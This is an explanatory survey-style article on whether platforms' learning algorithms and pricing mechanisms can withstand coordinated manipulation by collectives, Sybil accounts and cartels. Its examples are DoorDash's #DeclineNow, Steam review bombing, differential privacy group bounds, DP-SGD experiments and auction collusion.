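# Whether platforms can make learning algorithms robust to coordinated manipulation

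## One manipulator, many accounts and a cartel: the basic distinctions

Online platforms use machine learning to rank search results, recommend videos, set prices and screen job applicants. They train these systems largely on data that users supply, such as clicks, reviews, résumés and refused offers, so a user who knows this can alter the data to try to change the result. Computer scientists know a good deal about how to limit what one such user can achieve. Whether those limits hold when users pool their data and follow a common plan is a newer and less settled question.

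The platform is the organisation that trains the algorithm and deploys the result, and an agent is a person or firm that supplies data and may alter it. The platform collects records from its agents, fits a model by choosing the settings that give the smallest error on those records, and applies that single model to everyone. The model's predictions then affect the data the platform collects next. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video that a model predicts a visitor will like. The site displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The platform retrains on the resulting behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

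An altered record can therefore affect people who had no part in altering it. A single one among perhaps millions of records barely changes the model, but a group can supply thousands of altered records.

### Two campaigns

DoorDash, the largest US food delivery company, offers each order to one driver at a time, and the driver may refuse. In October 2019 two Pennsylvania drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that the app offered a refused order to the next driver for slightly more money, and started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow. The group had 40,000 members by 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay*. It told them to refuse any order that paid less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) puts the typical increase after a refusal at about 25 cents. At that rate, drivers must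 refuse a $3 order 16 times before it reaches the group's minimum, and a driver who refuses alone only raises the next driver's offer by 25 cents.

Nobody has reliably measured the campaign's effect on pay. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes an informal experiment in which selective drivers grossed $21.15 an hour and drivers who took every order grossed $12.41. The comparison shows how much an individual driver gains by being selective, but not whether the group raised offers overall.

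The other campaign took place on Steam, Valve's store for PC games. According to Valve's developer guide, *User Reviews*, Steam displays a score on each game's page based on its positive and negative reviews, and a game that falls below 40% positive is less likely to be featured. In early May 2024, Sony announced that Steam players of the shooter *Helldivers 2* would have to link a PlayStation account. Video Games Chronicle's *Helldivers 2 Steam reviews see a huge positive turn* reported over 100,000 negative reviews in less than 48 hours; Push Square's *Helldivers 2 User Reviews* (2024) put the week's total at around 300,000. Sony dropped the requirement the following Monday. Game World Observer (2024) reported that a post on the game's Reddit forum then urged all players to change their negative reviews to positive ones, calling the effort "Operation Clean Up". Within a couple of days,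 more than 200,000 positive reviews had come in.

Both cases are useful here because the behaviour is real and well documented, though neither is a pure example of machine learning. A Steam score is a percentage, and Sigg and colleagues model DoorDash's re-offers as a fixed mechanism, which they think gives a group fewer ways to influence the outcome than a trained model would.

### Who is behind a burst of similar data

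Suppose a platform sees several thousand records that all point the same way. Four different situations could have produced some or all of them.

A *single agent* controls one record and decides alone what to put in it. Many DoorDash drivers are single agents. They decide on their own to decline low-paying orders, judging by the pay per mile or the tip, and would do so even if the #DeclineNow campaign had never existed.

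A *Sybil operator* is one party that secretly controls many accounts. In February 2026, players noticed about 100 accounts with near-identical histories praising the farming game *Starsand Island*, some within the same half hour. The developer denied involvement and suggested that someone was using the praise to attack it, adding that this was not cheap because reviewers have to buy the game. PC Gamer's *'Please let us focus on making our game in peace' developer says* (2026) found the accounts suspicious but the evidence inconclusive.

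A *collective* consists of real people, each with a record of their own, who follow a common plan for altering their data. #DeclineNow qualifies easily, since it had a pinned statement of its method, a fixed threshold and moderators who suspended members for questioning the threshold. Where a collective serves its members at other people's expense, the word *cartel* fits better; Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, use it when they warn that an algorithm robust to any single agent may still yield to a group. (Whether a platform ought to resist a group of underpaid drivers is a separate matter from whether it can.)

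An *unplanned crowd* is a set of people who act alike, each for their own reasons. If an update breaks a game, thousands of owners may complain on the same evening without having communicated with each other.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Valve counts a review towards the score only if the account bought the game on Steam, which makes a Sybil operator pay for every vote but costs existing owners of *Helldivers 2* nothing extra. On free games, the Sybil operator pays nothing either. PCGamesN's *Highguard's rocky release proves that Steam reviews aren't fit for purpose* criticises this weakness. A perfect identity check would limit the Sybil operator to one account but would not weaken the collective. Platforms usually need no defence against an unplanned crowd, since its opinion is what they set out to learn.

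These cases are harder to tell apart in the data. The Integrity Institute, an organisation concerned with the conduct of online platforms, notes that coordinated activity often looks like the ordinary virality that platforms try to encourage. The reviews of *Slay the Spire 2* are an example. Players were already angry about updates when a separate wave of negative reviews arrived over a consultant the studio had hired. *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026) reports only that 65% of 51,859 recent reviews, or about 33,700, were negative, and that total can't be divided between the two grievances.

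Definitions of "review bomb" differ on whether coordination is required. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) makes it part of the definition, while Valve's definition asks for a large number of reviews and an aim of lowering the score. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*, Valve excludes a surge from the score when it considers the complaint unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game. Reviews from a collective therefore still count if its complaint is on topic.

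### The hard case: everyone follows one public post

Operation Clean Up is hard to place in these categories because it is unclear whether the players who followed the post were a collective or a crowd. They had no membership list and mostly did not know each other. Many must have been pleased with Sony's retreat and might have changed their reviews anyway.

Whether a group counts as a collective seems to depend mostly on whether a message specified what to change and in which direction, and whether people submitted something different because of it. Participants don't need to know each other or time their actions precisely. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term weak coordination for cases where participants share only a target and an action, and it points out that large campaigns have arisen from broadcast messages alone. On this reading,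 the players who switched because of the Reddit post formed a collective, while those who would have switched anyway were an unplanned crowd that happened to agree with it. If the post had only announced Sony's reversal, everyone who switched would have been part of that crowd.

The second test is counterfactual, so a platform can rarely apply it to a particular account. Estimates of a collective's size will usually have wide margins. One category can also sit inside another. Sigg and colleagues list a singer who asked fans to play a song repeatedly, build playlists and use multiple accounts, so each fan who complied became a small Sybil operator within a collective. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) describes the same mixture on a review site, where many individuals organised on forums and often held several accounts each.

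Members may also follow a plan badly or leave it to others. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites work on the difficulty of teaching users a common action across different types of device. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the second problem to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people are tempted to enjoy a group's gains without contributing to them, as when a DoorDash driver accepts an order at $6.75 after 15 colleagues have refused it.

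### The mixture model

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, supplied the model that most later work on the subject uses. Let P₀ be the distribution of records that the population would ordinarily supply. A fraction α of the population joins the collective and applies an agreed rule h to its records, for instance "add this phrase to your résumé". Call the distribution of the altered records P*. The platform then trains on

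P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

It has no labels showing which part each record came from. The collective chooses h to maximize a measure of success, S(α). Its critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a stated level of success.

The effect of a given α depends heavily on what the platform computes from P. With a Steam-like score, if a share q of ordinary reviews is positive and the collective posts only negative ones, the score becomes (1 − α)q. A game at 80% drops below the 40% line only when the collective writes more than half of all reviews.

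Suppose a classifier that tags freelancers' résumés with skills is trained on 10,000 résumés, and a certain odd phrase occurs in one ordinary résumé per thousand. A collective of 100 people (α = 1%) inserts the phrase into its résumés and gets them labeled "expert". About 110 training résumés now contain the phrase, and at least 100 of those are labeled "expert". Although the collective is only 1% of the data, it supplies most of the résumés with the phrase, so a classifier that learns the usual label for each pattern will tag the next person who uses the phrase as an expert too. Its treatment of everyone else hardly changes. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

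The same formula covers a Sybil operator with one adjustment. Members of a collective replace honest records with altered ones, whereas fake accounts are added to the honest data, so s fake accounts and n honest records give α = s/(n + s). A theorem stated in terms of α often applies to both cases.

The model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the collective's members are a random sample of the population, though real recruits to #DeclineNow presumably differ from drivers who did not join. The second is that everyone outside the collective carries on as before, but in the case Cantone and colleagues studied, the game *The Last of Us Part II*, other users answered the hostile ratings with a grassroots wave of favourable ones.

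### Strategic classification, and the same game reversed

Before 2023, researchers usually studied manipulation by users as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier f, and a Contestant, who sees f and may then change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he'll change from a rejected x to an accepted y whenever that costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features. It moves first, knowing how the Contestant will respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The formulation is still standard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

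The paper's example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, but parents can buy books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 on the scale above. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in (cost 1.96) but not 50 (cost 2). If the school sets its bar at 149, it admits exactly the children it wanted, because a family with 99 books would need to buy 50 more. However, families with 100 books have to buy 49 that they may not read.

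This defence works even when everyone manipulates at the same time, but it is designed for people acting individually. The school learned its rule from honest examples and doesn't change it after publication, so a family's result depends only on the books in its own home. A hundred families who plan together gain nothing over a hundred who buy books separately, unless they pass one pile of books from house to house, which lowers their costs but doesn't change the bar.

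Collective action targets the learning of the rule, which strategic classification takes for granted. Hardt and colleagues call their 2023 model a "conceptual reversal of strategic classification" because the users move first, anticipating what the platform will learn, and the platform then responds to the data it finds. An individual could try the same thing but has too small a share of the data to affect what the platform learns. The 2021 paper *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* had already examined the order of play. In some of the settings it simulated, both the platform and the agents did better when the agents led, and in others the order made no difference in the long run, so a reversal does not necessarily hurt the platform.

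### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

A single-agent guarantee is a proven limit on what one agent can change or gain by altering its data while everyone else's data stay fixed. A group guarantee is the same kind of limit for any set of up to k agents acting together. Both are called "robust", a term that means little without answers to four questions.

1. Who deviates?
2. How many may do so?
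3. What do the others do meanwhile?
4. What does the guarantee bound: the algorithm's output, the manipulator's gain, or other users' loss?

Under the school's rule, any number of families may deviate, but each does so alone, and the behaviour of the others is irrelevant because the rule is fixed. The guarantee is that the school's classification error stays low. It does not cover families who tamper with the records from which the school learns its rule.

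DoorDash's re-offers show how much the number of drivers refusing an order can matter. When one driver refuses, the price rises by about 25 cents, but that driver gets none of the increase. The mechanism is therefore robust to a single driver, in the sense that the driver can't gain from the re-offer. It isn't robust when many drivers refuse, because in the model of Sigg and colleagues the average gain across all workers is always positive. An individual driver does better by joining the group when orders outnumber drivers, but when there are many more drivers than orders, outsiders pick up what members refuse, and joining may cost more than it brings in.

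The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. De Toni and colleagues studied a recommender that uses clicks on a "Not Interested" button to keep the expected share of unwanted items below a set limit. They simulated a small group that pressed the button strategically. The false reports made the filter stricter, so the expected share stayed below the limit, if anything by a wider margin. But a group of 1% of users could reduce ranking quality for everyone else by up to 20%.

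## Limits on one person's influence, and how they weaken as the group grows

The simplest single-agent guarantee is *bounded influence*, which means that changing any one record moves a procedure's output by at most a fixed amount, whatever the other records contain. Suppose a site averages 1,000 ratings, each between 0 and 1. One rater can move the average by at most 0.001, by switching from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Fifty raters who all make the same switch move it by 0.05.

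The limit for fifty raters follows from the limit for one. If fifty raters change their ratings one at a time, each change moves the average by at most 0.001, so together they move it by at most 0.05. The limit for k raters is k times the limit for one. An average therefore has a group guarantee as well as a single-agent one, but the group guarantee weakens steadily as the group grows.

### Averages and thresholds

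Platforms often make decisions by comparing a number to a threshold. Say the site features a game on its front page only if its average rating is at least 0.70, and the game's average is 0.72. One hostile rater lowers the average to 0.719, and the game stays on the front page. Twenty hostile raters can lower it to exactly 0.70 without removing the game, but a twenty-first gets it removed. At the start, no rater could change the decision alone, but 21 of them together could reverse it.

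One person's influence was zero only in the original ratings. Once twenty people have switched, the next person decides the outcome, so we can't calculate the group's influence by multiplying zero by 21. A single-agent guarantee extends to groups only if it holds for every data set produced as the members switch one by one, which is why the definition above includes "whatever the other records contain". A platform that alters one record at a time in its current data and sees no effect has learned very little about what a group could do.

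A different deterministic rule would not help, unless it always returned the same answer. Dwork and Roth (2014) explain why in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. If a rule gives different answers on two data sets, and one is turned into the other a record at a time, then at some step changing a single record changes the answer. A yes-or-no rule that can give either answer therefore has to involve chance to limit everyone's influence on every data set.

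### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses randomness to limit one person's influence. Computer scientists developed it so that, for example, a hospital could publish statistics without revealing whether a given patient was in its records. It requires that one record barely change the output, so it also limits what one manipulator can do.

A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

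Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from M's own random choices. With ε = 0.1, one person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε = 1.105, so they could raise a 20% chance to no more than 22.1%.

The site can achieve this by adding random noise to the average before comparing it with 0.70. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a constant factor with each equal step away from zero. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 ratings, its typical size is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01.

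The group version takes a few lines. Let D₀ be the honest data, D₁ the data after one member has altered a record, and so on up to D_k. Each neighbouring pair differs in one record, so the definition applies at every step:

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S] ≤ e^{2ε} × Pr[M(D_{k−2}) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^{kε} × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

An algorithm that is ε-differentially private for one person is therefore kε-differentially private for k people. Although kε grows only in proportion to the group, the factor on probabilities is e^{kε}, which grows exponentially. For the game at 0.72, the calculation gives:

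| Raters who switch from 1 to 0 | Average before noise | Chance that the game loses its place | Actual increase | Largest increase the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 6.8% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.719 | 7.5% | × 1.105 | × 1.105 |
| 10 | 0.710 | 18.4% | × 2.72 | × 2.72 |
| 50 | 0.670 | 97.5% | × 14.4 | × 148 |

For fifty raters the guarantee is empty, because 148 times 6.8% is far more than 100%.

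The group succeeds in this example, but a group can fail even when the guarantee is empty. Suppose the game's average was 0.90 instead. Fifty hostile raters lower it to 0.85, and the chance that noise pushes it below 0.70 rises by the full factor of 148, but only from about one in a billion to about one in 6.5 million. The group has used all the influence the guarantee allows and still almost certainly fails. A platform therefore needs to know how likely the bad outcome was without the group, as well as the factor by which the group can raise that probability.

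Dwork and Roth think the limits should weaken as the group grows. They point out that if a survey replaced all its cancer patients with healthy teenagers, its estimate of how many people regularly run three miles ought to change. An algorithm that learns anything from a population has to respond when enough of the population changes, and differential privacy does not test whether the change was honest.

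### Counting people, records and shares

The group formula depends on the number of people, k, and not on their share of the data, α. With ε = 0.1, fifty people have a factor of 148 on a platform with a thousand users and on one with a hundred million. A large platform that wants protection against a fixed share must therefore choose a much smaller ε. To hold the factor to 2.72 for 1% of a million users, it needs ε = 1/10,000. For a plain average this is affordable, since the noise would again have a typical size of 0.01. For a trained model it is a different matter, and the experiments described below lost accuracy at values of ε ten thousand times larger. (Estimators designed for a corrupted fraction, a later subject, start from the share.)

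The formula also depends on what counts as one record. Dwork and Roth advise readers to check this in any claim of differential privacy, and use a social network as their example. An algorithm may hide one friendship or one whole person, and a person can have many friendships. If a platform's ε of 0.1 applies to each click, the factor of 148 applies to a single user who supplies fifty clicks. Even if ε covers everything in an account, the same factor applies to a Sybil operator with fifty accounts.

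Practical systems usually offer a weaker form, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the definition. The allowance grows with the group too. After two steps the bound is

Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^{2ε} × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ,

because the second step multiplies the first step's allowance by e^ε and then adds another δ. After k steps the allowance is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^{(k−1)ε}), which Dwork and Roth round up to k × e^{(k−1)ε} × δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the sum is about 0.00016 for ten people and 0.014 for fifty. At 93 people it passes 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee then excludes nothing.

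### How many records an attacker needs

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, restated the group bound in terms of what an attacker can achieve. Their attacker wants the platform to train a particular model and measures failure by a loss, such as the squared distance between that model and the one the platform actually trains. The attacker knows the whole training set and the learning method, but not the random noise, and may change k records. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, the expected loss cannot fall below e^{−kε} times its original value. To reduce the expected loss by a factor of τ, the attacker must alter at least (ln τ)/ε records. With ε = 0.1, halving it takes at least 7 records and a tenfold reduction takes at least 24.

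These numbers are minimums, and the true requirement may be far higher. Ma and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses a rule of thumb to pick which records to alter, then improves them step by step. It worked against two kinds of private learner once it could alter enough records, but it fell well short of what the theory allowed. They concluded that differential privacy seems to protect better than the bound predicts. They may be right, but the gap could also mean that a better attack was available.

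The theoretical guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero. No number of altered records can bring the expected cost to exactly zero under pure ε-differential privacy, but Ma and colleagues show that the bound for (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows a finite number of records to do so.

### Coalitions in an auction

So far this section has covered how far a group can move the output, but not whether its members gain. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people report honestly. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) observed that people have little reason to lie if no one's report has much effect on the outcome.

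Differential privacy limits how much a person's lie can raise the probability of each outcome, and therefore how much it can raise that person's expected satisfaction. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, shows that if satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, the gain is at most ε for ε up to 1. For a coalition of k people, the same reasoning limits the increase in expected satisfaction to a factor of e^{kε}. Avigad (2008), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, applies this limit to the coalition's total satisfaction, so it holds even if members use side payments to share their winnings.

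McSherry and Talwar mainly apply their method to pricing goods that cost nothing to copy, such as software. Bidders report what they would pay, and the seller wants the single price that brings in the most revenue. The seller draws a price at random rather than choosing the best one outright, with each price's probability proportional to e^(ε × revenue / 2). Prices with high revenue are much more likely to be drawn, but no single bidder can change the probabilities much.

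Suppose a seller offers software to 1,000 bidders, of whom 520 would pay $1 and 480 would pay 50 cents, and considers only those two prices. Revenue is $520 at the high price and $500 at the low one. With ε = 0.1, the seller picks the low price 27% of the time. The 520 bidders who would pay $1 want the low price to be picked more often, and they lose nothing by claiming to value the software at 50 cents, since they get no surplus at $1. One liar raises the chance of the low price to 28%, an expected saving of half a cent. Ten liars raise it to 38%. Fifty raise it to 82% and save each of the 520 about 27 cents on average, including the 470 who told the truth.

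The paper describes such mechanisms as "automatically resilient to coalitions", which is accurate for small coalitions. Roth suggests setting ε = 1/√n for n bidders, so that a single bidder's incentive to lie vanishes as the market grows. But with this setting, the guarantee against a coalition with a fixed share of the market is weaker in larger markets. With 10,000 bidders, ε is 0.01, and a coalition needs 100 members, or 1% of the market, to reach a factor of 2.72. With a million bidders, ε is 0.001, and a coalition needs 1,000 members, or only 0.1% of the market.

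Dwork and Roth concede another drawback. If no report affects the outcome much, every report a person could make, honest or not, is about equally good for them. The auction partly avoids this by making bids binding, since a bidder who exaggerates may have to buy the software for more than it is worth to him. A recommender that learns from clicks usually has no such penalty, so an organiser may find it easy to recruit people, because each of them loses almost nothing by clicking misleadingly.

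### Clipping and noise during training

Most platforms train models that are far more complex than an average or a price. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the model's settings in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of records and calculates, for each one, the change in settings that would most quickly reduce the error on that record. This change is derived from the record's *gradient*. The computer then moves the settings by a small multiple of the average change. One odd record can have an enormous gradient, so ordinary training doesn't limit its influence.

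Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) first clips each record's gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a chosen length C to length C. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC for each model parameter, and divides by the batch size. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 500, one record contributes at most 0.002 to the average, and the noise in any one direction is typically also 0.002, which is enough to obscure that record. Fifty records that all push in the same direction contribute up to 0.1, fifty times the typical noise in that direction.

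*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses the group bound as a guarantee for DP-SGD when someone alters several training records. At the common settings of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the group's δ exceeds 1 once thirteen records are altered, and the bound then guarantees nothing. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so a collective with 1% of them controls 600. The general group formula gives a platform no protection against a collective of that size.

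*Crowding Out The Noise*, published in full at a 2026 conference on fairness in computing, examines what happens in that range. It uses the mixture model from the previous section and asks how DP-SGD changes a collective's prospects. Its theorem measures success by how close the trained model comes to a target model that the collective wants. After T training steps, with high probability,

distance from target ≤ (1 − ηB)^T × (starting distance) + (σC/b) × Γ × Δ.

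Here η is the step size, b is the smallest batch size, and B, which is proportional to α, measures the strength of the collective's influence. Δ depends mainly on the square root of the number of model parameters.

The first part, the contraction term, shrinks with every step. If ηB is 0.01, less than 1% of the starting distance remains after 500 steps. For a collective half the size, about 8% remains. Without added noise, a small collective can make up for its size with more training steps.

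The second part is the privacy penalty, which more training does not remove. Γ equals (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B, which approaches 1/B as training continues. The remaining distance in the bound is therefore proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the collective's pull, so a collective half the size is only guaranteed to get within twice the distance. A larger clipping length C lets members pull harder but also increases the noise, which is proportional to C.

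The theorem assumes a very capable collective. Its members see the model at each step and choose data whose gradients cancel those from everyone else's data and also move the model towards the target. With α = 1%, each member has to cancel 99 other people's records on average. Clipping limits each member's gradient to length C, so they can do this only when the average clipped gradient of the other records has length at most C/99. That may be true late in training, when ordinary gradients largely cancel one another, but the condition is hard to meet at the start.

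### What the experiments found

The experiments in *Crowding Out The Noise* used a simpler plan, the planted signal, on four data sets:

- IT workers' résumés, where the collective inserted a small dash every 20 words and attached a chosen skill label
- MNIST digits, where it altered a corner patch or added a faint grid and labeled the image "8"
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where it used the same two signals with the label "ship"
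- records from a bank's marketing campaign, where it shifted one feature by a fixed amount and set the label to "0"

The researchers trained models at six values of ε from 1 to 15, with δ fixed at 0.00001, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then added the signal to every test record and measured how often the model gave the collective's label. They defined critical mass as the size of the smallest collective for which that rate was close to 100%.

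The critical mass rose as ε fell on all four data sets. The pattern also held for the other clipping lengths tested and, on the two image collections, for a method that sets the clipping automatically. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't list the critical masses, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Accuracy on ordinary test records, at the middle clipping length, was as follows:

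| Data set | Ordinary training | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The paper concludes that firms can't use privacy to prevent significant collective influence without making their models uncompetitive. This is clearly true for CIFAR-10. But the bank model lost only two points at the strictest privacy setting, which a bank might well accept. At some other settings it did slightly better than with ordinary training, perhaps because the noise prevented overfitting.

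The résumé figures need more caution because they count each skill separately, so a model gets credit for every skill it correctly leaves off a résumé. If most people have only a few of the listed skills, a model that assigned hardly any would still score well. The model may therefore have learned little at any of these settings, even though its score stayed at 86%.

This makes it harder to read the results as evidence of a defence, because clipping and noise slow down all learning. A model that has trouble recognising ships will also have trouble learning that a faint grid means "ship". A better test would compare a model trained with DP-SGD to an ordinary model of equal accuracy. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for minority groups. The algorithm treats an uncommon but honest pattern in a few hundred records much like a planted one.

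Privacy may also make a collective easier to assemble. The paper's economic model gives members two costs, the effort of recruiting enough people to overcome the noise and the risk that someone identifies them from the trained model. A smaller ε raises the first and lowers the second, so a collective whose members fear exposure could prefer some privacy. The model uses arbitrary constants and says nothing about where the balance lies in practice. (A platform might also cite privacy as a pretext for blocking workers' campaigns, which belongs to the later question of what it should resist.)

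### Why the theorem is not a defence

The theorem in *Crowding Out The Noise* gives a lower bound on the success of a collective that follows a certain strategy. A platform needs an upper bound on the success of any strategy. When the platform adds noise, the theorem's lower bound falls, but the success a collective could achieve doesn't necessarily fall with it. The collective might exceed the bound or switch to a strategy that the theorem doesn't cover.

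A platform needs bounds like those from Dwork and Roth and from Ma and colleagues, which cover every possible way of altering k records. But at the settings in these experiments, those bounds stop being informative after about a dozen records. For a collective of several hundred, the platform has no useful upper limit on the collective's success and no proof that the collective will succeed.

The measured critical masses are sizes at which collectives succeeded with particular signals. A collective that designed its records with clipping in mind might need fewer members, so a platform can't assume it is safe from groups below the measured size.

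## Guarantees that nobody gains by lying alone

A limit on influence holds whatever the manipulator wants. Mechanism design instead lets people change the result but ensures that a lie never changes it in their favour. This protection comes in three strengths.

- *Truthful equilibrium*: telling the truth is best for each agent as long as everyone else does.
- *Strategyproof*: telling the truth is best for each agent whatever the others report.
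- *Group-strategyproof*: no group can gain by a joint lie.

A truthful equilibrium is the weakest of these guarantees, because people who talk to each other can often agree to lie together instead. Carbon-credit markets, for example, pay landowners for carbon stored in soil, which the buyer can't measure. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several reporters estimate the carbon at one site and paying each according to how well their estimate predicts another reporter's. If the others are honest, a reporter does best by being honest too, since the others' readings centre on the true amount.

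The paper limits this guarantee to "noncolluding reporters". Under its scoring formula, two honest reporters can each expect a penalty of about 0.56, measured in units of the typical gap between two honest readings. If they agree beforehand to report the same number, whatever it is, the penalty falls to 0.23 because there is no gap between their reports.

Versions of group-strategyproofness differ in what counts as a gain for the group. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that rules out any joint lie that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. A weaker version rules out only lies from which every member gains. Neither version accounts for side payments. Suppose a joint lie is worth $5 to Ann and costs Bob $1. Bob would normally refuse, but if Ann pays him $2, they both gain. A rule that withstands side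 payments has to prevent every joint lie with a positive total gain.

### A price learned from reports

Suppose 100 people might buy a good that costs nothing to copy. Seventy value it at $10 and thirty at $6. The seller asks each person what the good is worth to them, then charges the single price that would bring in the most revenue. If everyone reports honestly, a price of $10 earns $700 and a price of $6 earns $600, so the seller charges $10.

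No buyer can lower the price alone. If one high-value buyer reports $6, a price of $10 still appears to earn $690. If eleven of them report $6, it appears to earn only $590, and the price falls to $6. All 70 high-value buyers then save $4 each, or $280 in total, of which the eleven liars get $44. The 30 low-value buyers, who would not have bought at $10, now spend $180, so the seller loses $100 overall.

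The pricing rule has a truthful equilibrium but isn't strategyproof. If ten people have already lied and the seller keeps the higher price in a tie, the eleventh saves $4 by lying too. Coordinated lying is also easy to carry out. The liars lose nothing if they fail, because a person who values the good at $10 gains nothing by buying it for $10. If exactly eleven lie, each has a reason to keep lying, because the price would go back up if one told the truth. By contrast, a DoorDash driver who joined #DeclineNow gave up paid work every time he refused an order.

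The seller can make the market strategyproof by calculating each buyer's price from the other 99 reports. For a high-value buyer, those are 69 high reports and 30 low ones. A price of $10 appears to earn $690 from them and a price of $6 appears to earn $594, so she pays $10. Her own report only decides whether she buys at that price, so a lie can't help her. Every strategyproof rule works in a similar way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg to show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each agent their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other agents' reports.

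A group can still change its members' menus, because each member's report helps set the menus of the others. If eleven high-value buyers report $6, the seller sets each one's price from 59 high reports and 40 low ones. A price of $10 would then appear to earn $590, less than the $594 from a price of $6, so each of the eleven saves $4. The seller's fix makes the market strategyproof but does not increase the number of liars needed to defeat it. Ten liars would lower the price for the other 60 high-value buyers but not for themselves, so the 60 might pay ten people to lie.

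### Collusion in auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people value an item at $10, $8 and $3 and bid honestly. The first bidder wins, pays $8 and gains $2. Nobody can gain by lying alone, because a person's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays.

If the second bidder lowers his bid to $3, the winner pays $3 and gains $7. He gains nothing unless she shares the $5 she saves, such as by paying him $2.50. He would have little reason to betray her during the auction, because to outbid her he would have to pay $10 for something he values at $8.

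This auction meets the weaker version of group-strategyproofness because only one person can win, so any group of two or more includes someone who ends up with nothing and can't have gained. It fails Chen and colleagues' version because the second bidder can help the first without losing anything himself. It also fails if side payments are allowed, because both bidders can then profit.

The pricing rule affects how easily bidders can sustain such an agreement. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (Brânzei, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions of several identical items, such as carbon emission licences, in which all winners pay the same price per item. The auctioneer can set that price at the lowest winning bid or at the highest losing bid. With a single item, the highest-losing-bid rule is the second-price auction.

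Suppose three firms bid for two licences, and each firm values a first licence at $10 and a second at $6. Firms A and B each bid $10 for one licence and nothing for a second, and firm C bids nothing. Under the highest-losing-bid rule, the price is zero and A and B get their licences free. C can't profit by raising its bid. To win a licence it would have to outbid A or B, and the outbid firm's $10 would become the highest losing bid, so C would pay $10 for a licence worth $10.

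Under the lowest-winning-bid rule, the price can be zero only if a winning bid is zero, and C could beat that bid with one cent. Brânzei and colleagues prove that no equilibrium under this rule has a price near zero when there are more bidders than items and every bidder has some use for every item. Under the highest-losing-bid rule, bidders can sustain any division of the items at a price of zero, and every outcome that is stable against group deviations has that price.

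The price is still zero when side payments are allowed. The bidders with the highest values first pay the others to bid low, then stop paying once the price reaches zero. This last step relies on the others not reacting, but a bidder who stops receiving payments could raise his bids in the next auction.

Brânzei and colleagues point to repeated auctions of fishing quotas in the Faroe Islands, where even inexperienced bidders kept prices at zero. They also note that the carbon auction in the northeastern United States uses the highest-losing-bid rule and has very low prices, though prices would also be low if licences were plentiful. They suggest using the lowest-winning-bid rule when the stakes are high, or making the number of items random.

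This doesn't make the lowest-winning-bid rule collusion-proof. The theorem covers a single auction, and firms that meet every few months could punish a defector by bidding high next time. The rule isn't strategyproof either, because a winner whose own bid sets the price would do better to bid less. (A seller can also look for bidding rings in the records, which belongs to the later section on accounts that act together.)

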